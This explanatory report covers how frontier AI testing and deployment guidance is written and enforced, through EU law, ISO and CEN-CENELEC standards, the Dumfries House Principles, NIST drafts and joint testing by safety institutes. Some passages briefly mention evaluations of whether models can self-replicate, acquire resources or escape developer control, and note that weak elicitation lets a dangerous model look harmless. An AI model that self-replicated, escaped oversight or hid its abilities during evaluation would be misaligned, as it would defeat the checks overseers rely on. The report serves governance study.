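# How guidance on testing and deploying frontier AI is written, relied on and enforced

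## What counts as guidance on frontier AI, and who issues it?

Guidance on frontier AI consists of published texts that tell developers of the most capable AI models how to test and release those models. Parliaments, standards committees, government institutes, industry associations and the developers themselves write these texts, and in December 2026 a British charity working with King Charles III added ten principles. A few of the texts carry fines, but most are not binding. They also overlap. For a company such as OpenAI, a European regulation, a Californian statute, several government guidelines and its own published policy may all cover the same test of the same model.

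### The vocabulary

OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March 2023 is a convenient case for learning the terms, because most of them apply to it.

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. GPT-4 was one in 2023 but no longer is. Legislators need a more stable definition, so they set thresholds, often based on the computation used in training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, while California's 2025 frontier AI statute sets its threshold at 10²⁶. The developer of a model between the two thresholds therefore has special duties under the European Act but none under the Californian statute.

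An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, a team at the Alignment Research Center, a Californian non-profit, tested whether early versions could copy themselves and acquire resources without human help, and found them ineffective at both. The team, which later became the independent non-profit METR, was an external evaluator, meaning an organisation outside the developer that tests its models. It could not train the model further for the task and never had the released version. Both limits concern elicitation, the effort a tester makes to bring out a model's full ability through prompts, tools or extra training. If that effort is weak, a dangerous model can look harmless.

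An auditor checks a developer's claims and practices against stated criteria, so it examines the company as well as the model. An accounting firm would be acting as an auditor if it went through a developer's records to see whether the developer had run every promised test.

A safeguard is a measure that lowers the chance or the harm of misuse or malfunction. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-4 to refuse requests for instructions on making dangerous chemicals. Deployment means making a model available for use. OpenAI deployed GPT-4 to the public when it opened the model to paying ChatGPT subscribers, but a company also deploys a model when it gives it to its own staff months before releasing it publicly. OpenAI published a system card with the GPT-4 release. A system card is a report in which a developer describes a model's tests, risks and safeguards.

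A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023. A technical standard is a document in which a recognised standards body sets requirements or methods for repeated use, such as ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on how an organisation manages its AI work. A harmonised standard is one that European bodies write at the European Commission's request and that the Commission cites in the EU's Official Journal. Anyone who follows a harmonised standard has a presumption of conformity, meaning that the law takes them to meet the duties the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. Under the AI Act, a code of practice is a voluntary text that providers of general-purpose models may use to show that they comply. The EU published its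 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025.

Guidance, the loosest of these terms, covers any published text on how developers should test or deploy models, binding or not. *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) is guidance in the everyday sense, issued by the UK government days before the first international AI Safety Summit. The government had also encouraged companies to publish their safety policies for the summit. Industry also publishes guidance. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report on how to test for dangerous abilities, comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded.

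### The texts by legal force

The table lists the kinds of text from strongest to weakest, with one real example of each. The Dumfries House Principles, in the last row, are ten principles that came out of the King's meeting with AI companies.

| Kind of text | Example | Issuer | What follows from ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | AI Act (2024) | European Union | The Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
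| Harmonised standard | prEN 18286, a draft on quality management for the AI Act | CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies | Once the Commission has cited the standard, a provider that passes it over forgoes the presumption of conformity |
| Code of practice | General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) | Independent experts, whom the Commission's AI Office convened | The provider has to show in some other way that it meets the Act |
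| Government guideline | *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* | UK government | No legal penalty; perhaps awkward questions from ministers |
| Industry consensus report | *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) | Frontier Model Forum | No legal penalty; perhaps pressure from other members |
| Company policy | Responsible Scaling Policy | Anthropic | Criticism, and in some places a penalty under statute |
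| Statement of principles | Dumfries House Principles (2026) | Ditchley Foundation | Criticism at most |

The second and third rows of the table get all their legal force from the first. The Commission can fine a company for breaching the Act, but not merely for leaving the code of practice aside. A company may comply with the Act in another way, but with less certainty, because it then has to persuade the AI Office that its approach is good enough. The draft standard also applies more narrowly than its rank in the table suggests. It covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, so it affects a frontier developer mainly when the developer's model is used in such a product.

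A text can also become more binding. California's statute requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, with a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. So although company policies sit near the bottom of the table, in California these frameworks work rather like laws whose wording the company chose. This gives developers a reason to be careful about what they promise, which may or may not lead them to promise more.

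Legal force is a poor guide to how useful a text is to the people running the tests. The binding texts require testing but give engineers little detail on how to do it. The AI Act, for example, requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art, but does not specify which ones. The Frontier Model Forum's report is not legally binding, but it explains in much more detail how to design a capability test.

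### The Dumfries House Principles

King Charles III brought AI leaders to Dumfries House, an estate in Scotland, in September 2026 to ask whether they could agree on a set of principles. About 60 people attended, according to Eastern Eye's *King Charles joins tech giants to set out principles for human-centred AI*. The Ditchley Foundation, a charity that runs discussions on international affairs, organised the meeting and then worked on the text in confidential talks with the participants. The principles came out on 4 December 2026, with a reception at Buckingham Palace. The contributors include people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, and from government, academia, civil society and philanthropy, according to the foundation's announcement, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026).

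Most of the ten principles concern what AI is for. As paraphrased in *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026), they describe AI as an essential engine of human progress and hold that it must serve people and the environment, that its benefits and burdens should fall fairly, and that it should create more fulfilling work and widen access to education. Others concern the companies' conduct. They hold that AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design, that caution at the frontier is common sense, and that humans must stay accountable where the stakes are highest, in both the physical and digital worlds. The text also addresses the companies' own position, stating, "Technical power confers no right to govern."

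Developers could act on some of the material under these headings. Eastern Eye lists rigorous testing before deployment and investment in ways to detect, measure and reduce risks. The National quotes a line on liability, that developers and deployers "should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) reports that the document also calls for international agreement on red lines for biological weapons, AI that replicates itself and attacks on critical systems. This call for red lines is the most specific item in the Principles, and it is addressed to governments as much as to companies.

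Reports differ on whether the companies signed the Principles. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, written for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, cites the BBC in calling Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories, and adds that it is unclear whether the Principles bind them. Freedom Bunker, a weaker source, reports that the companies helped with the drafting but that none has formally signed. It cites royal sources who take the companies' drafting and attendance as a sign of voluntary support. The Ditchley Foundation's own wording fits the second account better. It refers to participants and contributors, never to signatories, and the one company executive it quotes, George Osborne of OpenAI, "welcomes" the Principles. The safest reading is that six large companies took part in the drafting and at least one has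 publicly approved the result.

The Principles are not binding. The Ditchley Foundation, which issued them, states that the aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory system" but to frame human values and limits against which people can judge their choices. Freedom Bunker notes that the Principles carry no enforcement and no duty to report. A developer that released a model without any testing would go against the Principles, but they set no penalty for doing so.

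The participants do not present this as a defect. Demis Hassabis, the chairman and co-founder of Google DeepMind, praised the initiative for looking beyond regulation to questions about values and international cooperation (Khaleej Times, *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI*, 2026). The King told his guests that the principles could never be the final word on such a fast-moving subject (LBC, *King warns 'little time to lose' to protect humanity from AI threats*). This defence has some merit, because companies that compete hard and disagree about whether to slow down may be able to agree on a page of values even if they could not agree on a test protocol.

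Reaching that agreement meant leaving the Principles imprecise. Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed them in the Ditchley Foundation's announcement and described the work still to do: settling who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, testing and monitoring systems as they change, and being equipped to step in when something goes wrong. Testing and deployment guidance is mostly about these tasks.

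The Principles could still matter indirectly. ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes Prime Minister Andy Burnham's plan to use Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies to negotiate a global AI agreement, which leaders would ratify in Manchester in November 2027. A company that helped draft a call for international red lines might be embarrassed to oppose them there. This is a guess, though, and the Principles have no sanction other than embarrassment.

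### Why there are so many texts

Formal standards bodies work by consensus, and an international standard commonly takes about three years. If a committee had started one on the day OpenAI released GPT-4, it would have finished around March 2026, long after GPT-4 was out of date. Shorter and weaker texts come out in the meantime. The Dumfries House Principles took under three months from first meeting to publication, which was possible because nobody had to agree on a measurement.

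Governments have also chosen different instruments, and a developer that sells everywhere faces all of them. The EU legislated. Britain has mostly left AI to the regulators of the sectors that use it. In 2023 it set up an AI Safety Institute to study the risks of advanced models, but gave it no regulatory powers. It hosted the AI Safety Summit the same year, where the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) committed the governments present to the view that AI should be safe, human-centric and trustworthy. The declaration is a statement of principles much like the King's, but it has the backing of states. US states have passed their own laws, while the White House has relied on a voluntary accord with the leading companies. LaCasse reports that the companies agreed in December 2026 to deadlines under that accord, with outside evaluation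 partnerships due by the end of the month.

The third cause is that developers have the models, the computing power and many of the people who know how to run the tests, so officials who want to write sensible requirements have to ask them. The British government did this openly in 2023 when it encouraged companies to publish their safety policies before the summit.

The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that a British frontier AI bill should largely keep thresholds, evaluation metrics, model access and reporting formats out of primary legislation and delegate them to competent, well-resourced authorities, because capabilities and safety practices change so quickly. It also argues that the British government's AI institute should not become a regulator, because that would threaten its standing as a trusted technical body. Both proposals are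 reasonable, and both would increase the number of documents, since the statute would need detailed rules beneath it and the body that knows most about testing would issue its findings separately from the body that can impose penalties. Delegation also depends on the authorities having enough skilled staff. Without them, companies would be left to settle the details themselves.

### Authority, updating and enforcement

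Because so many bodies issue guidance, it is often unclear who has the authority to say what a text means. The Dumfries House Principles call for rigorous testing, the AI Act calls for state-of-the-art protocols, and a company's safety framework sets the company's own requirements. A developer could satisfy its own framework and still fall short of the Act. In Europe, the Commission and ultimately the courts can decide whether it has complied with the Act, but their decision does not bind California, and nobody is responsible for ruling on what the Principles mean.

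Guidance is hard to keep current because developers find ways to get more ability out of the same computation, while a figure such as 10²⁵ operations stays in the law until someone changes it. The AI Act gives the Commission the power to amend its threshold. The Ditchley Foundation's announcement calls the Principles a beginning but gives no date or procedure for revising them.

Enforcement depends on someone noticing a breach and being able to act on it. If a text requires no reports, as with the Principles, outsiders may never learn that a developer skipped a test. A deadline makes a breach easier to spot but does not set a penalty. LaCasse found it unknown what, if anything, would happen to a company that missed the dates in the White House accord.

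## How does a formal standards body make an AI standard?

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are private organisations in Geneva whose members are national standards bodies, such as BSI in Britain and DIN in Germany. They run a joint committee on information technology, JTC 1, whose subcommittee SC 42 writes international AI standards. SC 42 follows the general ISO/IEC rules and the JTC 1 procedures in ISO/IEC's *Consolidated JTC 1 Supplement 2023* (2023).

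Companies take part through national standards bodies. An engineer at Google who wants to shape a standard joins the AI committee of a national body. That body may then nominate the engineer as an expert, but the body casts the vote.

### From proposal to publication

A national body usually proposes the project. The committee's P-members, the countries that participate actively in it, vote on whether to start, and several of them must promise to send experts. Those experts form a working group and write a working draft. Once the group agrees on a text, the committee circulates it as a committee draft, and the national bodies send comments until they reach consensus. In ISO, consensus requires only that nobody with an important interest keeps opposing the text on a substantial point, so it need not be unanimous.

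The next version, the draft international standard, goes to an enquiry vote. Every full member of ISO may vote, and the committee's P-members must. The draft passes if two-thirds of the P-members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If 30 P-members and 10 other countries vote, at least 20 P-members must vote yes, and there can be at most 10 no votes overall. So if 10 P-members vote no, a single no from any other country blocks the draft. Under the ISO/IEC directives, most other decisions need only a simple majority of the P-members voting.

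The times below come from Standard Norge's *Opplæringstrinn II*, a training course by Norway's standards body.

| Stage | Who decides | Default time for the ballot |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | P-members | 12 weeks |
| Working draft | Experts in the working group | No ballot |
| Committee draft | P-members | 8 weeks; the committee can skip this stage |
| Enquiry | All full members | 8 weeks for translation, then 12 weeks |
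| Final approval | All full members | 8 weeks, but ISO skips this stage by default |
| Publication | ISO and IEC offices | No ballot |

By default, a project has 24 months to reach the enquiry stage and up to 36 months to reach publication. The ballots and translation in the usual sequence take only 40 weeks in total, so most of the three years is spent writing the text and dealing with comments. Shorter ballots would therefore save less time than going straight from the proposal to the enquiry, which a committee can do if it already has a good text.

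ISO does not pay the experts. The ISO/IEC directives count their time as part of a standard's total cost, along with travel, the national bodies' spending and the Geneva offices. The national bodies mainly fund those offices through their dues. The experts' employers usually pay for their time. A large AI company can spare an engineer for three years of meetings far more easily than a charity or a start-up can.

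### What the AI standards require

The best-known product of SC 42 is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to control its work with AI. An organisation that adopts it has to write an AI policy, assess the risks of its systems and their effects on people, choose controls to deal with them, audit itself and fix the problems it finds. The standard suits a hospital that buys AI software as well as a company that trains frontier models.

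An organisation can pay a certification company to check that it meets ISO/IEC 42001. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had this certification. A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006 (2025), sets out what certifiers' auditors need to know about AI and how certifiers should plan and staff an audit.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows little about whether a particular model is dangerous. Suppose a developer's procedures require it to test whether each new model can help someone make biological weapons, and its staff write a weak test. An auditor can check that the developer assessed the risk, gave someone responsibility for the test, kept the results and followed its own rules. The auditor does not have to run the model or find out whether better elicitation would have changed the result. The developer could keep its certificate and release a dangerous model. The standard is about management,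 so this is not a defect in it, but it would be a mistake to treat the certificate as a safety test.

The 42119 series covers testing. Its first published part, ISO/IEC (2025) TS 42119-2, applies the existing ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 software-testing standards to AI systems. Testers choose test practices and techniques based on the system's risks. "TS" stands for technical specification, a document that needs committee approval but not a full enquiry vote, and that ISO uses when a subject is still developing. *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026), by the certification company SGS, which earns money from assurance work, called the part a significant step forward.

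The later parts come closer to what a frontier developer does. Part 3, which ISO/IEC (2026) lists as a draft, covers ways to verify and validate AI systems, including formal methods, simulation and evaluation. Part 7 covers red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. According to ISO/IEC, it will give technology-neutral guidance on how to identify risks, choose objectives and plan the attack. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* project page says that work began in April 2025 and lists it as an approved work item, an early stage.

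### How a European standard gains legal effect

European standards differ from ISO's in that the law can attach a benefit to following them. Since 1985 the EU has generally limited its product laws to "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to standards. The AI Act takes this approach to high-risk systems. Article 17, for example, requires their providers to have a quality management system, and a standard describes one in detail.

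The European Commission described the process in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It starts when the Commission sends a standardisation request to the European standards organisations. The Commission sent the first request on AI in 2023, before the AI Act had passed, and an amended one in 2025. CEN and CENELEC, two of these organisations, had already set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. Their members are national standards bodies and committees, as at ISO and IEC. JTC 21's experts write the drafts. The national members then comment on them in a public enquiry and normally hold a formal vote.

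Commission officials observe this work but do not draft. Seven have observer status in JTC 21, and five of those seven belong to the AI Office's compliance unit. They attend meetings, explain the law and warn the experts when a draft starts to depart from it. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together and what each should cover.

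Once CEN and CENELEC finish a standard, the Commission checks that it agrees with EU law, leaves no room for arbitrary choices and contains tests that others can reproduce. If satisfied, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, and the presumption of conformity begins only then. The European Parliament or a member state can object later, and the Commission can respond by restricting or withdrawing the citation.

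The presumption of conformity applies only to the duties the standard covers. A company that follows a cited standard on quality management is presumed to comply with Article 17, but not with the requirements on accuracy or cybersecurity. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) confirm that following the EU code of practice for general-purpose models gives no such presumption.

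An international standard does not automatically create a presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act. The European Commission examined ISO/IEC 42001 and ruled it unsuitable for Article 17, because it defines risk differently and its management system has a different overall objective. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on the organisation's own objectives, while the Act is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and rights. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 may help a company organise its work, but it does not bring the presumption.

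### The delay and its effect on the law

The Commission first wanted the standards by April 2025. By October 2025, CEN and CENELEC were aiming for the last quarter of 2026, about a year and a half late. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the unusual measures they adopted in response. A small group of already active experts would finish the six most delayed drafts, and a draft that did well in the public enquiry could skip the formal vote. In that case, JTC 21 would address the enquiry comments in the next version of the standard, so the first version could gain legal effect with faults that people had already pointed out.

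According to the law firm CMS, critics said that a smaller drafting group weakened the principle of consensus, and drafters inside CEN and CENELEC argued that the process was likely to do serious harm to standardisation. Supporters replied that the public enquiry remained and that the measures were temporary. Outsiders can object during a public enquiry, but objecting to a finished draft is harder than helping to write it.

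CEN and CENELEC adopted the first standard, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It sets requirements for the quality management system that Article 17 demands. At the end of that month, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) called it the first harmonised standard for the AI Act, which was a little early because the Commission did not cite it until October. Now that it has been cited, providers who implement the standard are presumed to conform with Article 17, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026).

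The other main standards are less far along than EN 18286. The draft on risk management went out for enquiry in May 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *AI Risk Management*, 2026). After EN 18286 had come out, Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, still listed that draft as under development, along with those on logging, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity and the accuracy of computer vision. A provider of high-risk systems can therefore get the presumption of conformity for its quality management, but not yet for most of what the Act requires of the system itself.

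The delay in writing standards helped postpone the law's high-risk duties. These were due to apply from August 2026, when companies would have had hardly any standards to follow. In July 2026 the EU adopted Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It moved the start to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. The main reasons the EU gave in the recitals were that standards and other compliance guidance were late, and so were the national authorities meant to enforce the rules.

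Legislators also chose not to tie the new timetable to the standards. In November 2025 the Commission had proposed linking the start of the duties to the availability of standards and other support, with final dates as a backstop. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the final law has fixed dates instead and advises companies not to count on another extension. Fixed dates seem the better design, because under the original proposal a slow standards committee could have delayed the duties, and some of its members work for companies that might welcome a delay.

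None of this postponed frontier developers' duties as providers of general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. The Commission has been able to fine these providers since August 2026.

### No standard for testing frontier models

None of the standards described here, published or in draft, gives a method for testing whether a frontier model can help make a biological weapon, break into a network or escape its developer's control. Neither SC 42 nor JTC 21 appears to have a project on this, though another standards body may have started work on it.

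The nearest ISO/IEC project to a standard for testing frontier AI is Part 8 of the 42119 series, on assessing the quality of systems that take text prompts and produce text. ISO/IEC lists it as an approved work item with a draft prepared by a working group. It treats safety as part of quality, uses red teaming and covers how to analyse and document results. These methods could be useful to a frontier developer, but the proposal in BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8* is aimed at chatbots and summarisation, and its scope does not mention dangerous capabilities, thresholds or elicitation.

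In Europe the gap exists partly because the Commission's request covers high-risk systems, and the Act deals separately with general-purpose models. JTC 21 also had little freedom to add the subject itself. In September 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC stopped registering new proposals without a direct link to the request until the public enquiry on the requested standards was over. This was reported in *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025) from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which leads the JTC 21 group that works on widening participation. A proposal on frontier evaluation would have had to wait.

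Capability tests are also hard to standardise. The Commission's checklist requires tests that others can reproduce, but the result of a capability test depends on elicitation. Two competent teams with different tools and amounts of time may reach different conclusions about the same model. A committee could still standardise how testers report their elicitation, which might be more realistic than standardising the test itself.

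Many countries may lack the people to write an AI standard. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, used public information to assess the readiness of 24 countries. It found that most were relatively well prepared in their institutions but weaker in technical safety and evaluation. Standards committees draw their experts from these countries, but the assessment is only indirect evidence of a shortage because it measures published arrangements rather than skill.

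### Is the consensus process worth it?

Defenders of the process say its slowness makes its standards more legitimate. They argue that a country is more likely to accept a text that it has voted on and its experts have debated than one a company or a foreign government wrote alone. In Europe, the national members of CEN and CENELEC have to adopt a European standard as their own national standard, so a company has one text to follow across the continent.

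The process has also given some influence to people outside the large companies. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, chairs the JTC 21 working group on quality and risk management. The European consumer body ANEC says in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) that its experts contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning and pressed for clear requirements.

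International acceptance is a weaker argument for AI standards than for standard bolt sizes. In 2024 JTC 21 declined to develop its standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with ISO and IEC because of "the specificities of the European context", according to ETUC's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 5* (2024). A company that sells in Europe and elsewhere may therefore have to follow two sets of standards on the same subject. More discussion may not produce a common standard if countries want different things from it.

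The first objection to writing standards by consensus is that it is slow. JTC 21 adopted the project for EN 18286 in 2024 and published the standard in July 2026. That took about two years, well within ISO's usual limit, but still missed the original deadline. A slow committee can easily handle a management system standard, because good record-keeping changes little from year to year. Methods for testing frontier models change much faster, so a two-year process would suit them badly.

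Taking part is also expensive, and public funding covers only part of the cost. The European Commission gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and ETUC €366,000 for all their standards work, not only AI. The Commission acknowledges that such groups still struggle with the length of the process, its cost and a lack of skills. The environmental group ECOS, which also gets funding, seems to follow the AI work without actively joining the technical discussions.

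Whether large companies dominate is harder to settle. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the Ombudsman that AI standard-setting was "heavily unbalanced and dominated by a few large companies". The Commission responded by citing a 2025 questionnaire, which found that civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts in JTC 21. It also argued that industry should be central because the work needs technical expertise and companies are the main users of the standards.

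The questionnaire is weak evidence because a count of experts does not show who writes the text or who can afford to attend every meeting. An "independent" expert may also be a consultant with corporate clients. Outsiders cannot check whom the experts work for, because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each one. The European Commission says it holds no official statistics on participation and no record of the experts' affiliations. Under CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct, participants must not reveal each other's identity or affiliation without consent.

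Confidentiality is hard to defend for texts that will have legal effect, though it may help experts to speak freely and compromise. Corporate Europe Observatory wants the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients and the minutes to be public. The Commission has refused to release the preparatory documents, saying that release would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, later called on the Commission to make the process more transparent, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (27 November 2026).

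## How do government institutes, evaluators and companies write guidance?

The standards committees have no project on testing frontier models for dangerous abilities, so other organisations have written most of the guidance on that subject. They use different methods, each of which has produced a text, though some are unfinished. A US agency publishes a draft and invites comments, and a network of governments runs the same tests and compares the findings. METR, the non-profit whose team tested GPT-4, collects what companies have already promised. An industry association writes up its members' practices, and a group of evaluators sets the terms on which its members will work.

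### The American and British institutes

In 2023, the UK government launched a taskforce with £100 million and later that year turned it into the AI Safety Institute. The institute designs and runs its own tests to inform governments, and in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* it describes its evaluation team as one of the largest in the world. It changed its name to the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025.

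The US Commerce Department also set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and does not regulate companies. The American institute seems to have had much less money. EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, a machine-generated wiki page and so a weak source, puts its initial budget at $10 million.

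The US AI Safety Institute could test new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before and after release under agreements the companies signed in August 2024, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. In November, the institute and its British counterpart published a joint evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In February 2025, it authorised a company, Scale AI, to test models on its behalf. This gave smaller developers a way to have their models tested, and they could choose whether to share the results with the institute.

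The Trump administration then changed the institute's name and emphasis. NIST (2025) told its staff and partners in June that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had announced plans to turn the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). At an awards ceremony in May, Lutnick had said that companies wanted somewhere to have a model checked, and that "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

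By November 2026 the centre had its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The tasks listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* match, almost word for word, those that ETCentric and the non-profit SSTI reproduced in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". CAISSI develops guidelines, makes voluntary testing agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks. It also represents US interests against foreign regulation that the administration finds burdensome, an awkward task for an organisation that also helps to write international guidance. NIST's description includes no budget or headcount.

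Officials can also see unreleased models outside CAISI's agreements. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that lets developers submit their most advanced systems for a national security review of up to 30 days before release. O'Brien (2026) reports in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* that the director of the National Security Agency leads the decision on which models qualify. Lessons from such reviews may never reach public guidance, because the government has reasons to keep them secret.

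### Public comment: NIST AI 800-1

In October 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required the Commerce Department to produce guidelines for testing "dual-use foundation models", the order's term for general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public safety. Staff at the US AI Safety Institute wrote them and published a first draft, NIST AI 800-1, in July 2024. The guidelines are voluntary and concern deliberate misuse, such as someone using a model to help build a chemical weapon. They set seven objectives for developers, from identifying possible misuse to disclosing how they manage the risk.

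More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented on the draft, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) argued that nobody could yet measure misuse risk well, and asked the institute to label a practice "aspirational" where it had no technical guidance to offer. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, asked in *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) for a way to report misuse after deployment and for attention to systems in which several models interact. Schuett, Williams and colleagues submitted *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research non-profit in Oxford. It was at least their third submission to NIST on AI that year. Public comment periods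 are open to everyone, but in practice they favour organisations that employ people to write comments.

The institute published a second draft on 15 January 2025. It added an appendix on measuring misuse risk and two long ones, on chemical and biological risk and on cyber risk, so the appendices are now longer than the guidelines. It also expanded its guidance for developers who release their models openly and for other companies in the supply chain, such as cloud providers. Throughout the draft, it stressed "marginal risk", the risk a model adds to what people could already do without it.

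Some of this matches what commenters wanted. A footnote in the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) acknowledges that the state of the science may prevent some objectives from being fully met, in which case the practices serve mainly as steps towards them. This is close to what SIIA requested. The AI Alliance, a coalition that favours open models, claims that NIST adopted many of its recommendations. In its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), the Center for AI Policy, a group that campaigned for stricter AI rules, also welcomed several changes in line with its earlier feedback. It is hard to tell how much either group influenced the text, because NIST listed the changes without naming the commenters behind them.

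Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, five days after NIST published the second draft of its misuse-risk guide, AI 800-1. NIST still kept the comment period open until 15 March. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a civil liberties group, sent comments, as did the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a biosecurity centre (*NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, 2025). An update to an article by the audit firm BABL AI, *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024), described the guide as an active project as of August 2025. NIST does not appear to have published a final version by December 2026, more than two years after the first draft.

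The loss of the executive order probably explains only part of the delay. The draft was also based on the National AI Initiative Act, which is still law, and CAISSI names biological, chemical and cyber risks as its priorities. NIST could therefore finish at least the appendices on those risks without departing from the current administration's policy. Meanwhile, developers can follow the second draft, but they cannot know whether NIST still supports every part of it.

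### NIST's AI consortium

NIST also takes advice through a consortium, which it announced in November 2023 and which started work in January 2024. More than 280 organisations joined what was then the AI Safety Institute Consortium to help develop guidelines and measurement methods. The consortium's role in AI 800-1 is unclear. When NIST announced the second draft, it credited the public comments and did not mention the consortium.

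In May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium and widened its aims to include innovation and the adoption of American AI. FedScoop read the change as part of a trend away from safety. The new name and stated aims support that reading, but NIST also restarted the task group on chemical and biological security. Another of the six task groups writes "zero drafts", early but fairly complete drafts of standards that NIST hands to private standards bodies. This could help those bodies write standards faster.

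The consortium is less open than a public comment period. Only organisations can join, and they must sign a research agreement that names every individual who takes part. Foreign organisations may apply, and there is no deadline. Members may publicly describe their involvement only in wording that NIST has set, and must clear opinion articles with the agency, according to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*. By contrast, the public can request any comment on AI 800-1 under freedom of information law. NIST expected the work to resume in earnest in August 2026, so the new task groups have had little time to produce anything.

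### Joint testing: the International Network

Ten members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK took over as coordinator in December 2025, according to its science and technology department (DSIT, 2025).

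The Network has several institutes run the same tests and find out why their results differ. The American, British and Singaporean institutes tried this before the Network's first meeting, on Meta's openly available Llama 3.1 405B model, and found that small differences in method could change the results. For example, if one team shows a model five solved problems before each question and another team shows it none, their scores for that model on the same questions might be several points apart, even if both report honestly. A government comparing scores from different institutes might mistake a difference in method for a difference between models.

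Singapore, Japan and the UK led a second exercise, on how well models keep to safety rules in different languages, according to the Network's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The institutes tested two open models in ten languages, and both another AI model and human reviewers scored the answers. The safeguards were stronger in some languages than in others. The two sets of scores did not always agree, so a tester who relied only on the automated ones could have misjudged how safe a model was in a given language.

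The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with tools. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the Network's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). Three members, including the EU's AI Office, ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Tests of agents can differ in more ways, such as which tools the agent has, how many attempts it gets and how long it may run. The institutes focused on these problems of method and did not try to rank the models.

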